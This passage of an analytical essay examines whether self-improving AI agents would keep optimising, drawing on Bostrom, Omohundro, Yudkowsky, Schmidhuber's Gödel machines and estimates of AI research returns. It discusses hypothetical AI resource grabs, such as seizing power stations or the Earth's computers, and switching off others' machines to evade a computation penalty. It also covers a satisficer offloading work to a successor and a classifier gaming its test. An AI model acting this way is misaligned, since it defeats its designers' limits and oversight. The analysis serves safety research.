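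However, the argument works only if greater capability keeps producing more paperclips. If the AI is already 99 per cent certain to get nearly everything it wants, more thinking can raise its chances by at most one percentage point, which would justify at most about 10 million years of delay. If it is 99.9999 per cent certain, reaching perfect certainty would justify only about a thousand years.

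How much is lost by waiting also depends on what the agent cares about. Bostrom observes that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the number who will die of old age during a delay. An AI with the same concern couldn't spend even a century improving itself before acting, however long the stars will last.

If the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, it should act after about a hundred years instead of a billion. But discounting doesn't give it a reason to stop improving after some date. Bostrom makes a similar point about resources in a footnote to his 2012 article. He imagines an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light prevents its territory from growing exponentially. The agent still has a reason to keep expanding. The resources it could get in 100 million years are worth almost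 nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would use to send a probe then, and the comparison between the two stays about the same.

The same applies to improvements in thinking. If an improvement costs *K* and brings a gain of *g* in each later decision, an agent that finds it worthwhile today would also find it worthwhile in 100 million years, as long as it then had an endless future. Discounting can make small improvements not worth making, but it doesn't make them less worthwhile later than now. Bostrom says in another footnote that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment in new technology, and the rule implies the same for investment in thinking.

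An AI can lose much more by waiting if it has rivals. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a rival will take everything, the AI loses about 10 per cent of its expected achievement by waiting a year, a hundred million times as much as it loses from stars burning unused. It should then act after about ten years instead of a billion. If becoming more capable would also help it beat the rival, it may have reason to improve for somewhat longer.

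### Can improvements pay for further improvements?

In these examples, the agent stops because its growth slows. If each improvement made the next one easier, as in I. J. Good's argument, growth might speed up instead. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Good's claim that once a machine far surpassed people at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

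The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to *k* further neutrons. With *k* below 1 the reaction would have levelled off, but *k* was 1.0006, so it doubled every two minutes until the physicists stopped it. Similarly, if each improvement leads to 0.9 of another of the same size, only nine more will follow the first. If each leads to 1.1, the process will grow until something else stops it.

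Yudkowsky gives arguments for *k* being below 1 and for it being above 1. For a low value, he points out that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step forward. If *w* units of work improve a system by the natural logarithm of *w*, a million units improve it by 13.8. If the system can then do 13.8 more units of work, the improvement grows by only about 0.00001. For a high value, he argues that human intelligence evolved without exponentially more natural selection at each stage. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. He therefore expects an AI's growth to be much faster than ours has been.

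A fall in the cost of improvement can matter as much as the benefits. Suppose the cost of each improvement in the earlier example, which began at 500, falls by 40 per cent each time because the agent gets better at improving itself. An agent with a million decisions ahead should now make 42 improvements instead of 11. If the cost halved each time, as the gains do, the agent should never stop. The endless series would cost only 1,000 in total, but it would add only 2 to each decision. The agent can become far better at its work only if the gains stay large.

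Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether this would happen in blog posts in 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. Hanson imagines a firm called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until it is productive enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but Hanson says that periods of rapid mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such periods in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

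Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. The team had a clear plan for improving its own tools and years to carry it out, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that useful tools require not only a few important insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

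Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further work. Engelbart's tools helped his team write and communicate, but they didn't improve the people doing the thinking. AI research seems closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. But those companies also have thousands of researchers and huge amounts of hardware, so Hanson's doubts about a small team working alone still apply. Even rapid compounding isn't always the best choice. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement gives an agent a decisive lead only if it is the fastest route to greater power.

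In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth in machine intelligence could keep accelerating for long. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond where nobody puts the fish back and the easiest ones are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry put far more labour and money into research that had become 18 times less productive. Machines might be better researchers than people, but Thorstad thinks they would still use up the easiest ideas first.

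He adds that one slow component can limit the speed of the whole system. If an AI can't speed up a tenth of its work, it will finish at most ten times faster, however much it speeds up the rest. He also points out that rapid growth can end. Under a famous 1960 model based on past trends, the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

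The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would bring at least a 10 per cent increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after many rounds of improvement.

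Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker, because whether returns are diminishing can depend on the scale we use to measure them. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But each rise of 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. So when the rating rises linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and an agent that wants to win cares about the odds.

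Thorstad also argues against a more dramatic claim than continual self-improvement, namely that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An agent that loses only a billionth of its prospects by waiting a year could find even very slow growth worthwhile.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers have recently tried to measure whether progress in AI software could sustain itself. They usually estimate the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems do all the research themselves, progress slows down if *r* is below 1, because good ideas become harder to find faster than the systems get better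 at finding them. Progress continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

This connects directly to when an agent should stop improving. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, that the speed of its research is proportional to its capability, and that *r* stays the same. For *r* below 1, its proportional growth falls to the cost of waiting, *c*, after

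$$t = \frac{r}{(1-r)\,c}$$

years. If waiting costs 10 per cent a year, an AI with *r* = 0.5 should act after ten years, and an AI with *r* = 0.9 should act after 90. If *r* is 1, the growth rate never changes, so an AI that starts improving never reaches a point where it should stop. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. The AI may then be right to start even when its first year of improvement is worth less than the delay, like the agent that had to buy many doublings of its computer's speed before they were worth the price.

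Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), the source of these estimates, say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that research on this question has relied on flawed data and models.

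Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single number can't capture the problem, because using one assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If the share grows too slowly, people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If efficiency grows too slowly, a fixed supply of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1.

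Tadepalli estimates the returns on the share of tasks at 3.45, well above 1, but the returns on efficiency at only 1.07. At that rate, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed for the next doubling. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The other published estimates he lists also fall on both sides of 1, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

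His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers' work could replace that computing power. In their basic model, researchers' work could replace it easily, so faster thinking might sustain progress on the same hardware. But when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra thinking was of little use without extra computers to test the ideas. Chan and colleagues add that training a leading system can take three months or more, which may limit how quickly each generation can improve on the last.

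An *r* slightly above 1 and an *r* slightly below 1 may look almost the same for many years, so we can't use these estimates to determine whether a self-improving AI would eventually have a reason to stop. They also measure how quickly research makes AI more efficient, not how much the extra efficiency would benefit an agent's goal. Sia, for example, should still deliver the milk today even if she could double her efficiency every month.

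## Goals that can be completed, and endless checking

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use a better plan for making them. Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent that wants only 32 might also keep thinking after it has made them, even though its goal seems complete. It could use spare resources to check that there really were 32 and that each met its specification, correct any errors, and then run more batches of tests. Each batch would raise the probability of success by less than the one before, but it would still raise it slightly, so the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

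Bostrom says the agent would behave this way "if there were no relevant cost" to doing so and "no alternative action with a higher expected utility". The example depends on these two conditions much more than on the paperclips.

### How often to count 32 paperclips

Suppose the agent has made its paperclips and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with them. Each check finds and repairs 90 per cent of the remaining faults. The first check raises the chance of success by 9,000 millionths, the second by 900, the third by 90, the fourth by 9 and the fifth by 0.9. If each check uses up a millionth of the goal's value, the agent should stop after four, leaving a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

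A much lower cost doesn't change this much. If each check costs a billionth of the goal's value, the agent should make seven checks, and if each costs one part in 10<sup>100</sup>, it should make 98. The agent keeps checking forever only if the cost is exactly zero. Even then, all the checks after the fourth would together add just one millionth to its chance of success.

The agent's goal is to have 32 paperclips, not to be certain that it has them, so checking helps only because the agent can fix any error it finds. If it had run out of wire and couldn't fix anything, counting again would not help.

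### Why a modest goal makes thinking cheap

Once its 32 paperclips exist, the agent is unusual in having no other use for electricity or metal. A check that ran a power station for a year might not use up anything it wants. Gallow's point that costs depend on an agent's goals is more persuasive here than it was for a machine that wants digits of π. People sometimes suggest giving an AI modest goals to keep it from wanting too much, but a modest goal can also remove its main reason to economise.

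The agent could still lose something if checking put the paperclips at risk. If it has to handle them, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining one beyond repair, that risk alone is enough to make it stop after four checks. By then, any further action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the paperclips is not worth taking, however much the agent would learn. Seizing a power station would usually not be worth it either, since its owners might retaliate. But Bostrom's footnote is part of his discussion of a superintelligence without rivals, which would have much less to fear from the owners.

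Having something better to do may not stop the agent from checking endlessly either. Suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance that a burglar will take a paperclip, and a lock would remove that risk. After three checks, the lock adds 10 millionths to the agent's chance of success and a fourth check adds only 9 millionths, so the agent should fit the lock first and then go back to checking its count. If these actions have no downside for the agent, it will keep finding small things to do as long as any of them helps.

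### Digits of π

Bostrom also imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. It can never finish, so it can always use more computers, and Bostrom expects it to try to get them. But checking its work delays new digits, so it has a good reason not to check endlessly.

Suppose the machine calculates a million digits an hour, and each hour's batch has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes the whole batch worthless. A check takes a thousandth of an hour and, as before, finds and repairs 90 per cent of the remaining faults. The first check saves 9,000 digits on average and takes time in which the machine could have calculated about 1,000. A second check would save only 900 and take just as long, so the machine should check each batch only once.

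An agent with an open-ended goal will therefore always want more hardware but limit its checking, while an agent with a completable goal may have no reason to limit it. The difference depends on whether the goal can be completed, not on whether it is mathematical. A machine that wanted only the first million digits of π could end up checking them as obsessively as Bostrom's agent checks its paperclips.

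### What happened when someone proved the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave the best-known example of a completable goal leading to runaway behavior. He suggested that an AI program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how accurately we can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Proving it is a goal that an agent can complete, and it was proved in November 2026.

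Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he guided himself and Claude to the right setting for an argument that already worked in a simpler case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

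Alpöge has not said how much computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extras for a smaller problem, and guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. We know more about OpenAI's solution, two months earlier, of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. At the public price Willison uses, which is for a different OpenAI model, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million. This is a lot of money for one theorem, but a tiny fraction of the Earth's resources.

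An agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have had no reason to seize the rest of the world's computers if it knew that a small share was enough and it stood to lose anything by taking more. But it couldn't have known in advance how much computing power a proof would take. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, and that Claude put the chance of one within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt that failed only months before, though it improved a related result. An agent that had planned its hardware around such forecasts might have built far too much. It also couldn't have been sure that its goal could be completed, since nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true.

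Claude's situation also differed from that of Minsky's machine. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. From this case we can learn roughly how hard one problem was with a skilled mathematician involved, but very little about what an agent would do if a proof were its only final goal and it controlled its own hardware.

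The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis gives us a real example of checking. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another after just over three minutes on 64. The day after the release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

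They got there by using different checks rather than repeating the same one. They confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, compiled the code on many machines, and used checkers that different people had written in different languages. Two of these checkers came with a formal proof that they could not accept a false proof, so long as ordinary set theory is sound. It is also generous to assume that each check of the paperclips removes 90 per cent of the remaining doubt. If the agent's camera makes one bent paperclip look straight, counting again with that camera is as useless as gathering more of the forger's evidence.

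Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the proof could in principle still be wrong if all the verification programs had failed. Mathematicians don't keep running checkers indefinitely to rule this out, because they have other things to do. An agent that wanted only a correct proof, and had free computers and some way to fix an error, might never stop checking.

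### Writing the price into the goal

Designers could try to supply the missing cost themselves. A commenter on Althaus's *In Praise of Maximizing* (2015) points out that nothing prevents us from including the cost of a search in the problem the searcher is trying to solve. The agent would then maximise

$$V\,p - \lambda C$$

where *V* is the value of completing the goal, *p* is the chance of having completed it, *C* is the amount of computation and λ is the price of each unit. Halpern and Pass used a similar formula for agents that already found thinking costly. Here the designers choose the price, and the agent pays it even if it has no other use for its computers.

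This works well for the 32 paperclips, and the designers needn't be precise. If they set the penalty per check a thousand times too low, the agent makes seven checks instead of four. The penalty also limits how much the agent would do to improve itself. If each check loses it a millionth of the goal's value, its four checks and the remaining doubt together lose it five millionths. Even a perfect method that needed no computation would save only that much, so the agent shouldn't use more computation on a redesign than five checks would take.

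The penalty for thinking is harder to set when nobody knows how much thinking the goal requires. Suppose designers penalize Minsky's machine by a billionth of the proof's value for each hour of computer time. It should then begin if it is sure of finding a proof and expects to need less than a billion hours, which still permits an enormous amount of hardware. If the penalty is a thousand times larger, the machine will give up on a proof that it expects to take two million hours. To choose well, the designers would have to know roughly how difficult the problem was, and the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were off by about nine years.

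### Agents content with good enough

Another idea is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough by some fixed standard instead of maximising. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one with a target of nine paperclips on average. It meets that target once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, so it doesn't need to make more or keep counting the ones it has.

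Armstrong worries that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily meet its target by becoming a maximiser. An agent that always picks the best option will usually do at least as well, by the satisficer's own measure, as one that settles for less. So if the satisficer is unsure what decisions it will face later, becoming a maximiser is a fairly safe way to stay above nine.

"Want" is too strong a word for this, as some readers objected. If one plan is expected to produce 9.5 paperclips and another a billion, a satisficer with a target of nine finds both acceptable. It has no reason to prefer the billion, but it also has no reason to avoid it, which is the problem. The target determines only which plans are good enough, so something else has to determine which one the satisficer carries out.

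If the choice between plans is left to chance, the larger plans may be chosen more often. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that satisficers, like maximisers, tend to favour choices that lead to more possible outcomes, for most ways of assigning values to those outcomes. This result is about goals in general, so we can't infer from it what a satisficer with one particular goal will do.

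Other mild agents have similar gaps. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) defines an agent whose expected utility is never more than a small amount ε below the best it could get. If ε is 0.001, the paperclip agent may stop after one check, but it may also check a million times, because the definition allows it to do better than necessary. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such an agent has no special reason to keep this method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

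*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) offers a stricter rule, in which the agent aims for a result between a lower and an upper limit. If Armstrong's satisficer aimed for between nine and ten paperclips on average, the plan for a billion would no longer be acceptable. This limits the number of paperclips, but an agent could still think a great deal about how to land inside the range.

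### Whose thinking counts?

A penalty on computation could make the satisficer take whichever acceptable plan needs the least thinking. It would then normally make ten paperclips rather than become a maximiser. But it might be able to write a short program that makes paperclips forever, then switch itself off. If the designers penalise only the satisficer's own thinking, this plan could incur the smallest penalty. Omohundro expected systems to get around an aversion to altering themselves in much the same way. The penalty therefore has to cover computation that others do on the agent's behalf.

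It isn't obvious which computation to penalize. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own machines, so counting only Alpöge's computers would have missed much of the checking. An agent penalized only for its own computation could publish its results and let strangers test them. If designers instead penalized it for all the computation in the world, it could reduce the penalty by switching off other people's computers.

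The designers might penalize the agent only for the computation its actions add, compared with doing nothing. Someone would have to estimate the difference, and any computation the agent prevented would reduce the penalty. To remove the incentive to switch off other people's computers, the designers would have to penalize increases without rewarding reductions.

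## Whether self-improvement has an endpoint on fixed hardware

In most of the examples so far, an agent stops thinking because another step isn't worth the resources it would use. An agent that can't add to its hardware may also stop because there is no better program to switch to. Omohundro came close to this view between 2011 and 2014, when he worked out a theory of agents with limited computing power in which self-improvement leads towards a definite best design. He still expected such agents to have all the drives he had described in 2007.

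### Why no machine can be perfectly rational

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives a formula for perfectly rational action. At each moment the agent receives one of *S* possible sensations and takes one of *A* possible actions, and its life lasts *N* moments. To choose an action, it has to consider every course its life might take, with the utility and probability of each. Done in the obvious way, this takes on the order of

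$$N\,S^N A^N$$

steps. With ten sensations, ten actions and ten moments, that is 10<sup>21</sup> steps, which a supercomputer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. With 20 moments it is 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> steps, and the same computer would need nearly half a million times the age of the universe. A computer a hundred times as fast could look only about one moment further ahead. Cleverer methods avoid much of this work in some environments, but not in most realistic ones.

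Russell and Subramanian make a similar point about chess in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program can eventually find the right move by searching, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on time. A perfect tournament player would have to make the best move before the clock ran out, and they say no program on an ordinary computer can do that.

### The best mind for a small computer

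Omohundro therefore considers "rationally shaped" systems, which do as well as their computing power allows. He imagines a perfectly rational designer who searches all the systems that fit within some limit on time and memory and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Real design processes only approximate this, including evolution shaping organisms, markets shaping companies, and a self-improving AI shaping its own later versions.

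In slides from 2011, Omohundro puts mental abilities in the order in which they become worth having as computing power grows:

- **A fixed action.** If there is food at the left end of a corridor and an electric shock at the right end, the best design always moves left and has no use for senses.
- **A fixed response.** If the food is at the centre of a grid and the shocks are around the edge, the agent should sense which side of the centre it is on and move towards the middle.
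- **Learning.** If the agent has two levers to pull and doesn't know how often each pays, it should try both and then stick with the better one.
- **Memory of particular events, then deliberation.** The agent keeps a record of what has happened to it, and later plans with a model of the world.
- **Metareasoning, then self-improvement.** The agent manages its own thinking, and finally models and redesigns every part of itself.

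Full rationality comes last, because an ability can be useful and still not be worth its cost. Suppose an agent has two levers, and each lever's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can't learn gets a payoff half the time on average, while one that knew which lever was better would get it two-thirds of the time. Learning is therefore worth at most a sixth of a payoff per pull. If the agent has only two pulls, remembering whether the first one paid raises its expected total from 1 to just 1.08, so the best design has no memory if memory costs more than 0.08 of a payoff.

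Omohundro's slides show this trade-off with graphs of utility against computing resources. The curve rises steeply at first and levels off as the agent nears full rationality, and a straight line shows what the resources cost. The agent does best where the curve is furthest above the line. In a simple environment, the curve levels off early.

For example, suppose each unit of computing costs 1 and the first adds 8 to the agent's utility. In a simple environment, where each further unit adds a quarter as much as the one before, the agent should buy two units. In a complex environment, where each adds 80 per cent as much as the one before, it should buy ten. It then gets 89 per cent of the utility that unlimited computing would bring, and any further unit would add less than it costs.

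The slides end this part of the argument with the conjecture that self-improving minds approach the best mind for their computing resources. Omohundro (2014) lists the same convergence in *Positive Artificial Intelligence* without calling it a conjecture, but neither set of slides contains a proof. The earlier slides also include the claim that fully rational systems "have no need" to improve themselves.

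Omohundro's theory accounts for the resources that thinking uses, and he still concluded that sufficiently powerful systems would have all the drives. He also expected weaker systems to seek resources and improve themselves until they could act on their drives. But if his conjecture is right, an agent that can't get more resources has less and less left to improve. This supports (b), that agents will pursue better cognition, much more strongly than (c), that they will do so without limit.

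Omohundro's claim about weaker systems is also hard to reconcile with his own ordering. The best design for a very small computer may be a fixed response, and a system with that design doesn't plan to change itself. An agent must be able to reason about its own design before it can decide to change it, and that ability comes late in his ordering.

### A best program exists

Russell and Subramanian give a precise definition of the best design. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program its hardware can run:

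$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in L_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* is the set of programs it can run, and *V* is the average utility of running program *l* across the environments **E** that the agent might face, weighted by their probability. As in Halpern and Pass's work, the definition applies to programs instead of single actions, so it never requires an agent to do something that no program could make it do.

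*Costly Thinking and the Case for Unlimited Cognitive Self-Improvement* uses the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the machine can hold at most about 2<sup>67 million</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one program does at least as well as all the others, and an agent running it couldn't gain by switching to another.

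A program's score under the definition depends on everything that happens while it runs, so an agent running the best program may still learn a great deal about its opponents. But learning also has an endpoint on fixed hardware, at least in quantity, because once the memory is full, the agent has to delete or compress something to store anything new.

Another of their examples is small enough to solve completely. An agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The most accurate rule has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected value by itself is 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule has an expected value of 0.25, and no other order or selection does better. An agent that does this cannot improve further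 with the same three rules and the same computer.

An agent can improve without extra hardware before it reaches that point. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. When about six letters arrived a minute, running several rules in the best order did about 7 per cent better than running the best single rule.

### Why an agent may never find it

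An agent can't find the best chess program by trying every possible program. If it had tested a billion programs a second since the beginning of the universe, the number tested would have 27 digits, while the number of possible programs has 20 million digits. It can search more cleverly, but to know that a program is the best, it has to rule out all the others somehow.

Getting close to the best program is easier than reaching it. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for some kinds of decision rule, an agent can learn from practice to come within any chosen margin of the best program, with high probability. A smaller margin takes more practice, so the agent will usually have a reason to stop a little short of the best.

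Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that takes the opposite approach and never changes itself without a proof. The Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, all the software (including the searcher itself), what is known about the environment, and the machine's utility function, which takes the cost of computing into account.
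3. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than carrying on as before.
4. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't switch to a rewrite, it keeps searching for a better one, so before switching it has to prove that the rewrite beats waiting for all those it might find later. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and produces 1 unit an hour while it searches. It finds a rewrite that would produce 1.5 units an hour, partly by deleting the proof searcher, for a total of 1,500. If another 600 hours of searching would turn up a program that produces 3 units an hour, waiting would yield 1,800, so the machine shouldn't switch. If finding that program would take 800 hours, waiting would yield only 1,400, so it should switch at once.

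In the second case, the machine ends its own self-improvement because it concludes that stopping better serves its goal. Schmidhuber allows for this in *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, where he says that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be the best one.

Schmidhuber's theorem shows only that switching is better than waiting, given the machine's axioms and search method, though he calls these rewrites "globally optimal". Although the program that produced 3 units an hour was better, the machine was right not to look for it. So a Gödel machine may stop well short of the best program for its hardware.

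A Gödel machine can also miss good rewrites because it can't prove that they are good. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much without a proof either, but engineers routinely adopt changes that have only passed tests. Still, the machine's axioms can include probabilities, so it could sometimes prove that a well-tested change is a good bet. It also doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine the machine uses constantly, and takes a negligible part of its lifetime to make, the proof may be short.

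The machine can't conclude that no improvement exists just because it has failed to find a proof of one. If its program for the task is already perfect, it may keep searching for a better one, using time it could have spent on the task. Its program as a whole then isn't the best, because the same program without the searcher would do better. The machine can correct this only if it can prove that it should stop searching.

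The argument that a best program exists depends on the limit on memory. Schmidhuber cites a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who showed that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. A machine with unlimited memory could keep finding faster programs for these problems forever, but a machine with 8 megabytes can't, because only a finite number of programs fit in its memory.

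### Do imperfect agents climb all the way?

A best program can exist without agents being drawn towards it. In *Let's talk about “Convergent Rationality”*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2019) doubts that agents are always drawn towards ideal rationality. He suspects that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but that there may be limits they can't cross by improving themselves. He compares this to starting from any whole number and repeatedly adding one, which never reaches infinity.

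Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify data and is scored on its accuracy. Some data are ambiguous, so it can't get a perfect score by making better predictions, but it could get one by changing the test so that every example belonged to the same category. An agent that tried only to maximize its score would do this if it could, but he reports that typical learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. More data and computing power make them better at predicting, but not necessarily at pursuing a goal.

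A commenter defended convergence with the example of an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers made it certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the same certainty, because it expects any intelligent system to discover that 51 is prime. The successor will then correct the error.

This works only if the agent doesn't check. If it asks the successor whether 51 is prime before handing over control, it will mistake the right answer for a fault and try to repair it. A Gödel machine with the same error among its axioms could prove that any rewrite was an improvement, because the statement that 51 is prime contradicts the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, and anything follows from a contradiction. Schmidhuber's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the axioms are consistent.

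Other commenters thought the answer depends on the kind of system. One said Krueger's thesis is true only of systems built to pursue goals, not of programs like Google Maps. Another said some kinds of irrationality will disappear and others will stay. For instance, an agent that cares only about the next hour will build a successor that cares only about its own first hour. Krueger agreed and said this was the point of his comparison with counting.

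One commenter questioned who bears the burden of proof, arguing that designers shouldn't rely on systems staying irrational if there is even a 1 per cent chance that they become more rational by themselves. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that systems tend to become more rational.

People may also create this pressure themselves. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, says that military and economic competition will make designers want systems that act approximately rationally. Elsewhere, he gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, which has to weigh the harm an incoming missile would do against the price of two $50,000 interceptors. A system like this could become more rational with each version without ever trying to improve itself.

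### From better programs to more hardware

Once an agent has the best program for its hardware, it can do better only by getting more hardware or changing its circumstances. The agent with three decision rules could get no more than 0.25 from any program. On a computer four times as fast, its best program would be worth about 0.58.

An agent may prefer faster hardware long before it has the best program. Russell and Subramanian describe a general-purpose program that has no information about the kind of deadline it will face. On a computer four times as fast, it outperforms the best program for the three rules running on the original computer. If faster computers are cheap and good programmers are scarce, buying the faster computer is the sensible choice.

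Omohundro accepted that the endpoint moves when the hardware grows. His 2011 slides propose extending the theory to "expanding minds", which can increase their own computing resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* predicts that systems will become more rational as they acquire more of these resources. A larger computer can run programs that the old one couldn't, so the agent has a new best program to look for after each expansion.

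This makes the drive to think better partly a drive to acquire resources. An agent that rewrites its program uses only what it already has, but the extra hardware usually belongs to someone else. Whether the agent will try to get it depends on what the owners want in return, whether they would resist, and what else the agent cares about.

More hardware also has diminishing returns. With the three rules, doubling the computer's speed raises the best result from 0.25 to 0.455, an increase of about 0.2. The next doubling adds 0.12, the one after that adds 0.06, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. Even an infinitely fast computer would raise the result only to 0.7, the value of the best rule's answer.

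### Will cheaper resources keep the process going?

Bostrom's case for indefinite optimising relied on resources getting ever cheaper. The example with three rules shows how fast their price would have to fall. Each doubling of speed brings half the gain of the last and, if speed is proportional to hardware, needs twice as much hardware. An agent that pays for its hardware will therefore keep optimising only if the price per unit falls by at least three-quarters with each doubling.

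That would be extraordinary for a company buying computer chips, but not for the agent Bostrom has in mind. Its self-copying probes build more probes from materials they find on the way, so once the first one succeeds, the agent can acquire the rest of the reachable universe using almost no more of its own resources.

But the agent still can't use the same matter for both computers and paperclips, however little it gave up to acquire it. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips controls *G* stars and uses *C* of them for planning, and that poor planning wastes a fraction 1/*C* of the others. It makes the most paperclips when

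$$C = \sqrt{G}$$

An agent with a million stars should use a thousand of them for planning, and one with a trillion should use a million. So the agent will keep adding computers until it stops expanding, but planning will take up a shrinking share of its resources.

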